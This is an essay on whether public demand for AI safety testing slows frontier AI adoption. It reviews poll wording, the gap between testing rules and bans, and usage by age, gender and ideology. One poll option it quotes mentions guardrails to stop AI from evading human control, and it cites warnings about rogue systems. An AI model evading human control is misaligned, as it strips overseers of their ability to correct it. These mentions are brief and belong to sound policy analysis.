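# Does public demand for safety requirements slow the adoption of frontier AI?

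## What would it mean for public caution to slow AI adoption?

Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, AI products have reached levels of use that the personal computer and the internet took years longer to reach. The Economics Observatory contrasts this spread with public concern about AI in daily life, which outweighed excitement in nearly every country that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025. Many people also tell pollsters that companies should show powerful AI to be safe before selling it, even if that slows progress.

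If governments and companies acted on public demand for safety requirements, new systems would presumably reach customers later, and fewer people might use them. It is far from clear that this is happening. A late release is not enough to show it, because products can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the public, and a delay does not necessarily reduce AI use.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI in much the same way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no threshold of computing power. Legislators need a criterion they can measure. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), covers any general-purpose model whose training took more than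 10^26 computing operations. The law can therefore still cover a model that is no longer among the most capable.

A pre-deployment requirement is a condition, such as testing, outside review or approval, that a model must meet before customers may use it. These requirements vary in strictness. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but no official has to approve the deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a much stricter approach, "release gate regulation", in which regulators would authorise deployment based on independent tests and could require more testing or better safeguards first. A poll respondent who says AI should be "tested first" might have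 either approach in mind, but only the second would let regulators keep a finished model from customers.

Release is the moment a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company. (Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not yet count as "deploying" it.) General availability means release to all customers. In a staged release, a small vetted group gets the model first and everyone else gets it later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*, reported that the model would go first to a few organisations that the US government had approved. Wider access may also come with different conditions. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos has modified safety constraints and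 restricted access.

Adoption means both the share of people or firms that use a product and how much they use it. A firm that halves its use still counts as a user, so the share alone would not reflect the change.

### Why a late release need not mean less use

Suppose an accounting firm uses an assistant that runs on developer A's current model. Developer A promises a better model for March but holds it until June for safety tests. In April, the accountants are still using the old model as before. If they badly want the new abilities, they can subscribe to developer B's service. The release is three months late, but the firm's use of AI has not fallen.

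Still, nobody at the firm is using A's new model, and if the firm stays with the old one, it uses less *frontier* AI than it would have without the delay. Anyone who claims that caution slows adoption therefore has to specify whether they mean adoption of one company's product, of frontier models as a class, or of AI in general. A delay can substantially reduce the use of one product without changing the use of AI in general.

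Software developers routinely switch models in this way. Fortune (2026) describes OpenRouter, a marketplace where they mix and match models from different providers, and reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends "lower-level work" to Kimi, a cheaper Chinese model. Some customers cannot switch as easily, such as a hospital that has spent a year getting one supplier through its checks.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this mathematically. The paper is about attackers and defenders, and models with both harmful and useful applications, but the mechanism also applies to ordinary customers. Each actor has several routes to an adequate substitute, each with its own rate of success. The wait ends when any one route succeeds, so the rates add. If the total rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt).

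If a delay lasts three months, a customer who would find a substitute in one month on average (λ = 12, a figure chosen only for illustration) has about a 5 percent chance of still being without one when it ends, and loses a little under one month of use on average. Commey's baseline rate for defenders is 0.70 per year, an average wait of about 1.43 years. At that rate, the chance is 84 percent and the average loss is about two and three-quarter months, almost three times as much. The loss therefore depends heavily on what counts as an "adequate" substitute, since, as Commey notes, a model may substitute for another at one task but not at the next.

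### The argument in four premises

The claim that public demand for safety slows adoption rests on a chain:

1. Most people want safety requirements to come before release.
2. That wish reaches the people who decide when and how products come out.
3. Those people delay or restrict products because of it.
4. The delay or restriction lowers adoption.

Polls are direct evidence of what people want, and their headline results are lopsided. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a British survey in which 89 percent preferred proof of safety to speed. Such results would support the premise that the public wants caution if the majority held across pollsters and years, and when the question mentioned a downside, but would count against it if the majority disappeared under different wording. That is a real possibility, because *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for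 governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in terminology can produce vastly different answers.

Whether the public's wish for caution influences decision-makers depends largely on salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, not which side they take. A politician can safely ignore a view held by nine in ten voters if none of them votes on it. Evidence of influence would include elections decided by voters' views on AI, legislators who change position after a campaign, or internal company documents that list public opinion as a constraint. Britain offers evidence against it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parker found that its government had yet to propose a bill eighteen months after the election.

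The third premise is the hardest to establish because it makes a causal claim. A good test would compare places that are similar except in public opinion and check whether products arrive later where people are more worried. Minutes or letters showing that an official or executive chose to wait because of public pressure would also help. The premise would fail in any case where products came out on schedule despite the pressure, or where the decision-makers had another sufficient reason to wait. The passage of a law is weak evidence for the premise, since a disclosure law like SB 53 can meet part of the public's demand for safety requirements without delaying any launch.

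Testing the last premise requires usage data. The data would need to show use falling, or growing more slowly, in places where customers lost access, compared with places where they kept it. If customers switched to other AI products, the premise would be false for AI in general, though perhaps not for the delayed product. A rapid catch-up after release would rule out a lasting reduction, since a delay may postpone adoption by a few months without changing its eventual level.

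### Five routes from opinion to adoption

Personal choice is the most direct route from public caution to slower adoption, because the people who worry about AI also decide whether to use it. Those who distrust it may not use it. Gallup finds that Americans who trust AI less also tend to use it less, but the causation could run in either direction, since people who never try a product have little occasion to come to trust it. Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices show they want. The two need not conflict here, since someone can want AI to be tested and still use it, just as a driver can want compulsory crash tests and still drive to work.

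In business purchasing, managers, hospital boards and procurement officers buy for others. They may hold off because customers or staff object, or because nobody can tell them who is liable when something goes wrong. Parker cites a study in which a large majority of British general practitioners saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and adds that major insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Caution seems to slow adoption in these cases, but because the absence of safety rules is holding buyers back, a requirement might speed them up.

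Legislation and courts turn public opinion into legal obligations. The Economics Observatory regards the European Union's AI Act as the clearest case of public caution becoming regulation. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to smaller measures, such as the bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Boston, and to the easy credit state attorneys general can win with voters by investigating AI companies.

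An executive can order restrictions on a model within days, faster than a legislature can pass a statute. Because this involves no vote and little public debate, it is harder to tell whose wishes prompted the order. It may reflect the advice of security agencies, even though officials answer to voters in the long run.

The last way public caution could slow adoption is through the companies themselves, which care about their reputation, staff and investors. The LessWrong essay argues that a company that senses public hostility will infer a risk of future regulation and spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which warns investors that social concern about AI could lead to restrictions and harm its business. The same article observes that money was still pouring in, so the risk had not yet deterred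 investors.

### What would have happened anyway?

The effect of public demand on a delay is the difference between how long the delay lasted and how long it would have lasted if the public had been indifferent. If a government holds a model for four weeks and its security agencies alone would have insisted on three, public demand accounts for one week. If the agencies would have insisted on all four, public demand accounts for none of the delay, even if ministers cited opinion polls to justify it.

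Nobody can observe how quickly AI would have been adopted if the public had been indifferent, so the case that public caution slowed adoption has to rest on comparison and on ruling out other causes. There are several other causes, and each has produced delays.

National security is the most prominent reason other than public caution for governments to restrict frontier AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, link the tighter oversight to fears of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A government could have such fears without any public pressure.

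Faults or hazards in the model itself can also cause delays. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to a headline from the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the downloadable files of its GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company cited the model's increased skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Engineers who find such a problem may delay a launch regardless of public opinion.

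Privacy and competition law also hold products back, particularly in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed cases in which Meta blamed the EU's data protection regulation, Apple blamed its Digital Markets Act, and OpenAI blamed its AI Act. Of these, only the AI Act is a law about AI safety. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act again in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), saying that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for bringing its new assistant to European iPhones and iPads. In a reply included in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a European Commission spokesperson said that Apple had been unable to build a version that met European privacy and security standards. Companies and regulators both have a stake in how a delay is explained, so the reasons they give are not neutral evidence.

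A shortage of computing power can also slow adoption. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, paused new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for its latest model had strained its computers. Public caution had no visible part in the pause.

Public opinion can influence some of these causes. Communities in the United States have fought new data centres, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. If fewer data centres mean less computing power, public hostility may be partly responsible for a delay that looks like a supply problem. However, this hostility is often about electricity bills and is different from a demand for safety tests. Opinion and delay may also share a cause. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*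 (Huamani, 2026) describes AI executives backing a coordinated slowdown as warnings about rogue systems grew louder. An alarming incident can frighten the public and engineers at the same time, so public worry may not have caused a delay that came after it.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some writers think public opinion does slow AI, and *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues that stigma against researchers, companies and funders could slow it more than the harshest regulation. Others think people express caution but don't act on it, either because AI is a low priority for them or because, as Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Parker holds that safety rules build the trust that adoption needs, so meeting the public's demand for them would raise use. Still others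 think competition overrides public opinion because, as a commenter in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* puts it, the incentive to be first is too strong for public dislike to stop.

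## What does the public ask for, and how firm is the demand?

In nearly all American polls on AI, a large majority favors caution, but headlines tend to merge four different demands: slower AI development, testing of powerful models before release, official power to block a release, and an end to building more powerful systems. These demands would affect adoption differently. A developer might satisfy a testing rule in a few weeks, whereas a ban on building more powerful systems would leave customers with the models they already have.

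### Four demands

The public's view that AI is moving too fast is very stable. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) for the Pew Research Center, reports a February 2026 survey that asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three percent answered "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly". In May, YouGov (2026) put the "too fast" share at 71 percent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64 percent said "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". Those who said "too fast" included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

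But a legislator cannot tell from "too fast" what the public wants done. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Safety tests before release would not address that worry. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a similarly vague finding, that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expect AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent agreed.

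Survey questions about testing are more specific. In a 2025 Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72 percent of respondents chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent the companies themselves. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share supported making companies publish their test results. Only the review might hold a model back, so respondents either wanted both measures equally or did not notice the difference.

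Support for blocking releases was somewhat lower. Verasight found that 80 percent of adults would let the federal government stop the release of a system found to pose a risk, and 45 percent of all adults were "strongly" in favour.

Polls seem to conflict on a ban. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters support a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published eight days later, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

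### Conditions or a ban?

Much of that conflict disappears when respondents have to choose between policies. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. One option was mandatory safety and security standards, with guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Another was no regulation, which made users solely responsible for illegal activity. A third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

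| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards than when it was no regulation. The institute found the same pattern for local data centres: 57 percent preferred a ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the data centres' AI systems would have to meet safety and other standards. Voters who judge a pause bill by itself probably compare it with the government doing nothing, so the 68 percent for the Sanders–Casar bill may include many people who would prefer a testing law.

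Most respondents, then, want AI with conditions rather than no AI. Laws that matched their choices would delay new models but not prevent their release.

The length of the delay depends on the conditions. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. If no company can demonstrate that, the condition works as a ban, and it resembles the temporary ban that only 21 percent preferred to standards. But the 82 percent were responding to a proposal about AI "smarter than humans", not "more powerful than today's", and had no alternative policy to choose. Neither number is a reliable measure of how many voters want development to stop.

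### How much the wording matters

A majority supported federal oversight in all eight framings the institute tested, but support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. It was highest when the choice was between standards and no regulation, and lowest for federal national-security testing of the most capable models, which 23 percent opposed. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71 percent support and 13 percent opposition, while a formal pre-release review process had 65 percent support and 19 percent opposition. A politician who relied on the 78 percent figure could overestimate support for a particular testing programme by nearly twenty points.

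Poll results also depend on whether people can say "not sure." Support was 89 percent in Verasight's question on independent review, which recorded nobody as undecided, and 71 percent in the institute's question on mandatory testing, where about 16 percent took neither side. Without those people, the institute's figure rises to 85 percent (71 out of 84), so most of the difference between the two polls may come from how each handled the undecided.

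Verasight's own survey shows that some of the support is soft. Although 80 percent would let the government block a risky system, only 49 percent said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. Another 16 percent would leave the decision to the company, and 35 percent were not sure. In the blocking question, the system had already been "found to pose a risk", which is the point an official and a developer would be arguing about.

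Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all came from agree-or-disagree questions: 86 percent for a guaranteed off switch, 84 percent for Congress addressing the risk of losing control, and the 82 percent for demonstrating control first. The forced-choice questions are better evidence because respondents cannot agree with both sides.

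People may have different things in mind when they answer the same question. In October 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, secondraven asked 500 American adults a standard survey question, whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about. Half had agreed and a fifth had disagreed, but people who thought of their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers from people who thought of society. Someone who likes a chatbot but fears what AI will do to the country could sincerely answer either way. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research mostly from North America and Europe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warn that sampling and timing can also change results heavily.

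### Costs and rivals

Gallup partly tested whether people still support safety rules when told that the rules would slow AI development. Respondents chose between maintaining rules on safety and data security, with slower progress, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80 percent to 9, and 79 percent of Republicans chose them. However, Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and the word "maintain" may have attracted people who simply dislike removing protections.

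Rivalry with other countries did not change the result much either. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent wanted safety rules even if they slowed development, at least 59 percent of the sample must have held both views.

*Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) set the two aims against each other more directly. In that poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC's respondents had similar priorities. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

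One weakness of these tests is that slower national progress would not affect respondents in any way they would notice this month. A Politico poll on data centres suggests that a small personal cost can have a large effect on support. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23 percent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12 percent if it added $50. The higher bills are a cost of AI rather than of caution, so the figures do not show that support for testing would collapse. A fair equivalent would be to ask people whether they would wait three months for a better assistant, or pay more for one that had passed an outside review.

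### Who asked, and whom

Advocacy groups have a reason to word questions in their favour, and pollsters differ in how they find respondents. Some use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Others use an opt-in panel of people who volunteered to take surveys, then adjust the results to match the population.

| Source | Interviews | Respondents | Sponsor |
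|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Nationally representative US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Balara | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Fox News |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults from Pew's American Trends Panel | Pew Research Center |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, nationally representative | University of Pennsylvania centre |
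| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels | AI Policy Institute |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults, from random and targeted recruitment | Verasight |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults from a probability panel | AP-NORC |

The AI Policy Institute defends its panel by citing a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results. Because YouGov used identical wording, the exercise supports the sampling but doesn't show that the questions were unbiased. The no-regulation option in particular gave respondents little reason to choose it, so the 78 to 8 result probably overstates support for standards.

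The results by age also give some reason to doubt the institute's sample. The institute found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41 percent among voters aged 18–34 to 73 percent among those 65 and over. Pew found roughly the reverse, with 48 percent of adults under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the opposite patterns.

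Pollsters outside advocacy groups also find a general preference for caution. Fox News and Gallup each found that about 80 percent of respondents chose care over speed, and Pew and AP-NORC, using large samples, found majorities in favor of caution about the pace of AI development. The more specific claim that voters prefer standards to a ban by three to one is less secure because it rests largely on one advocacy group's poll.

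### Does it decide votes?

The pressure on politicians to act on these polls depends on how many voters care enough to punish inaction. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), reported on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, so AI safety could have been the top issue for only a minority of voters, and very likely a small one.

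Voters can still act on an issue that they do not rank first. Data centres featured prominently in several major races, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities opposed building them locally. But in the Politico poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts, and 21 percent named job losses. The part of AI politics that figures most clearly in elections is largely about power supplies and bills.

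Voters who care about AI safety have no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", a larger share than on any other issue. Partisans still disagreed widely, but less than on immigration or inflation. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, thinks whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach could benefit.

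The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of respondents expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without intending to change their own vote.

### Approval by whom?

Many Americans who want government checks on AI doubt the government would carry them out well. Pew found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

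Since 2024, the share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation has risen from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans has fallen from 70 to 61 percent. A Republican administration replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, so the responses probably reflect, in part, who was in office. Support for an approval requirement might shift in the same way if the approving agency answered to the president.

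This helps explain why independent experts did so much better than the government in Gallup's question about testers. Still, the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24, and required government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22. Among Verasight's respondents, 43 percent thought companies had designed the industry's own proposals mainly for their own benefit, while only 9 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public.

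People agree even less on who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The AI Policy Institute found a clearer view on preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own rules. It found that 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let them act until Congress does, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

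A testing bill could therefore have broad support in principle and lose much of it over who runs the tests. A bill that had outside experts do the testing and gave an agency the power to block would fit most of the answers above. But people with little confidence in the agency might still be dissatisfied after getting the law they had asked for.

### Other countries

Most people in Britain, like most Americans, want proof of safety. The British survey that Parker describes found a larger majority for it than Gallup's 80 percent, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to compare the figures.

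Ipsos, a market research company, asks a common set of questions in 32 countries, mostly about feelings and expected effects. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that about as many people say AI makes them nervous as say it makes them excited, and that these are often the same people. In Britain, 62 percent are nervous about AI products, against a 32-country average of 50 percent, and 29 percent are excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The United States, Canada and Australia are also among the more nervous and less excited countries, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), so American polls are a poor guide to world opinion.

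Trust in regulators varies as well. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Pew Research Center reports that most people in its survey trusted their own country to do so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. It finds lower expectations and more scepticism in Europe and North America. Trust in the regulator may make people more relaxed about AI, or general confidence in institutions may produce both. Either way, a Southeast Asian government could probably win public confidence in an approval process more easily than the US government could, although it may face less pressure to create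 one.

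## Do people who want caution use AI less?

The simplest way for worried people to slow AI is not to use it. But in the past two years, more Americans have taken up AI products while public opinion of the technology has worsened.

### Rising use, falling opinion

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that 24 percent used them daily. The two totals are not strictly comparable. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while in 2026 it reported how many "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might say yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the change in wording probably hides some of the growth.

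Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool by July 2026, up from 50 percent in late 2024, and that 27 percent used AI every day. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, which could inflate the result. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a random telephone poll from March 2026, also found that only 27 percent had never used AI tools. People who have tried AI but don't use it regularly probably account for much of the difference from Pew's 49 percent. YouGov found in March that 43 percent were in this group and only 22 percent were regular users.

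Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, and from 36 to 47 percent among adults under 30. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, August 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults' concern was growing.

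Worldwide use also rose. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million that August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed that mark by June 2026, sooner after launch than any other app. Google's Gemini, ChatGPT's largest rival, had 27.7 percent of the AI assistant market, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026).

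Caution could still be reducing use. If 60 percent of Americans would have used chatbots by February 2026 had nobody worried about them, then worry kept 11 percent of adults away, even though Pew's numbers rose steeply. The rise shows only that caution was weaker than everything that encouraged use, such as better models and free access. Epoch AI thought ChatGPT's growth might have slowed after August 2025, but it was too early to rule out noise, and growth may slow anyway when so many people already use a product. Comparing AI use among people who worry about it and people who don't would give better evidence.

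### Young, worried and online

The age group with the most negative view of AI is also the most likely to use it. The table gives results from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect AI to harm society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% |

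Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as those over 65 to use chatbots, but almost the same share of every age group says AI is moving too fast. Differences in caution therefore cannot explain why older people use AI less. Within each age group, however, worried people may still use chatbots less than unworried people do. Young people may use them more overall for other reasons, such as studying or having grown up online.

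Comparisons between individuals give mixed results. In the YouGov poll, 39 percent of regular users expected AI to have positive effects on society and 26 percent expected negative ones. Among people who had never used AI, about 60 percent expected negative effects and almost none expected positive ones. The difference in worry was much smaller in the Rutgers survey. Half of all adults were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of daily users, which implies about 51 percent of everyone else.

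The two surveys probably measured different things. People can worry about a technology they find useful, but they are less likely to use it regularly if they think its effects are mostly bad. But the YouGov result is only a correlation. As with trust, using AI may shape people's opinion of it rather than the reverse, or an office job may lead someone both to use AI and to think well of it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's opinions first and their use some months later, which neither poll did.

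### Does worry explain the gender gap?

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), Oxford researchers Stephany and Duszynski tested the link between worry and use more closely by comparing men and women. They analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults, conducted in two waves in 2023 and 2024. In their sample, 20.9 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was about 5 points overall, but 9.3 points among people concerned about AI's environmental impact and 16.8 points among those concerned about its effects on mental health.

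They next trained statistical models to predict who was a frequent user. The models drew on people's education, occupation and knowledge of AI, and on an index of their concerns about mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. The models were only moderately accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, they would correctly pick out the frequent user 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

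One analysis matched people from the two survey waves by age, gender, education and occupation. Among young adults, greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with an increase in use from 14 to 34 percent among women and from 22 to 38 percent among men. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but the two increases were similar in size (20 and 16 points), so the result is weak evidence that optimism matters more for women's use.

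Stephany and Duszynski state that none of these results is causal, since the survey sampled different people each year. The size of the gender gap also does not show whether worried people use AI less than unworried people. The largest gap, 45.7 points, was among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health and also knew a lot about AI. A gap that large means at least 45.7 percent of the men in this group used AI weekly, more than twice the rate for men in general, even though they saw it as a risk to mental health.

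More recent American data suggest that worry does not stop women from trying AI. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 39 to 50 percent among men and from 28 to 47 percent among women between 2024 and 2026. The gap almost closed even though women remained more pessimistic, with 43 percent expecting AI to harm society, compared with 36 percent of men.

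Men still used chatbots more often than women. In the Pew survey, 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women used them daily. The women's rate was about three-quarters of the men's, as it was for weekly use in Britain. YouGov found a similar pattern by political ideology. Very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71 percent to 61) but less likely to use it regularly (18 percent to 28). Liberals were also less likely to expect AI to have positive effects.

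Caution may therefore affect how much people use AI more than whether they try it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups differ in other ways. For example, Pew found that women were less confident than men in using chatbots and less likely to say that chatbots made them more productive. Either difference could reduce daily use even without concern about safety.

### Why non-users stay away

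*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked the 51 percent of adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Most of these reasons have little to do with the tests that governments propose for frontier models.

| Reason | Share of non-users calling it major | Could testing before release remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | Probably not |
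| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | Only if the tests covered data handling |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | Partly, if the tests measured errors |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | No |
| Others might judge them | 3% | No |

The survey did not list fear that powerful models are unsafe as a reason, so it cannot show how many people stay away because of it. Some of them may have chosen "not interested". But avoiding chatbots does little to protect people from the dangers that frontier testing is meant to catch. If a model helps someone make a bioweapon, people who have never used the model are in as much danger as those who have.

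Concerns about privacy and accuracy are more personal, and they might keep a substantial number of people from using AI. For 40 percent of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, lack of interest was not a major reason for not using chatbots. Better privacy or accuracy would be most likely to win over people in this group. But 67 percent of all non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and only 5 percent said they were very or extremely likely to.

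Many users share the concern about privacy. In the same Pew survey, 71 percent of adults thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user held this view, the remaining 20 percent of adults who held it must be chatbot users. So at least two in five users hold a belief that one might expect to keep them away from chatbots.

### Using AI without handing over decisions

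Caution more clearly affects what people want AI to do. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, would not allow AI any part in it. More would let AI assist, with 34 percent accepting this in hiring and 26 percent in parole.

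Better performance might not persuade people to rely on AI alone. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent would rely on just the AI, while 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human.

People who use chatbots themselves can keep the final decision. One in five adults in Pew's survey asks chatbots for medical advice, but they can ignore the answer or check it with a doctor. Having the final decision may also be why 51 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents use AI for research although only 21 percent trust its information most of the time.

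Loan applicants can't decide whether AI is used to assess them, because the bank chooses the software. Their objections to automated decisions can therefore reduce adoption only if the bank listens to its customers or a law requires a human to decide. The survey answers describe what people would permit, which may differ from what banks and employers already do.

### Is it hypocritical?

Calling for limits on AI while using it every day is not necessarily hypocritical, because one person who gives up AI loses all of its benefits and has almost no effect on the risks to society. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all of them held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone.

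A woman might get $200 worth of value a year from a chatbot and be willing to pay $300 a year to live in a country where outside experts test powerful models before release. If she cancels her account, she loses the $200, and the company still has a billion other users. Even if the danger fell in proportion to the number of users, the reduction from her leaving would be worth far less than a cent to her. If a testing law cost her $50 a year by delaying new models, she would still be $250 better off with the law. It therefore makes sense for her to keep using the chatbot and support the law.

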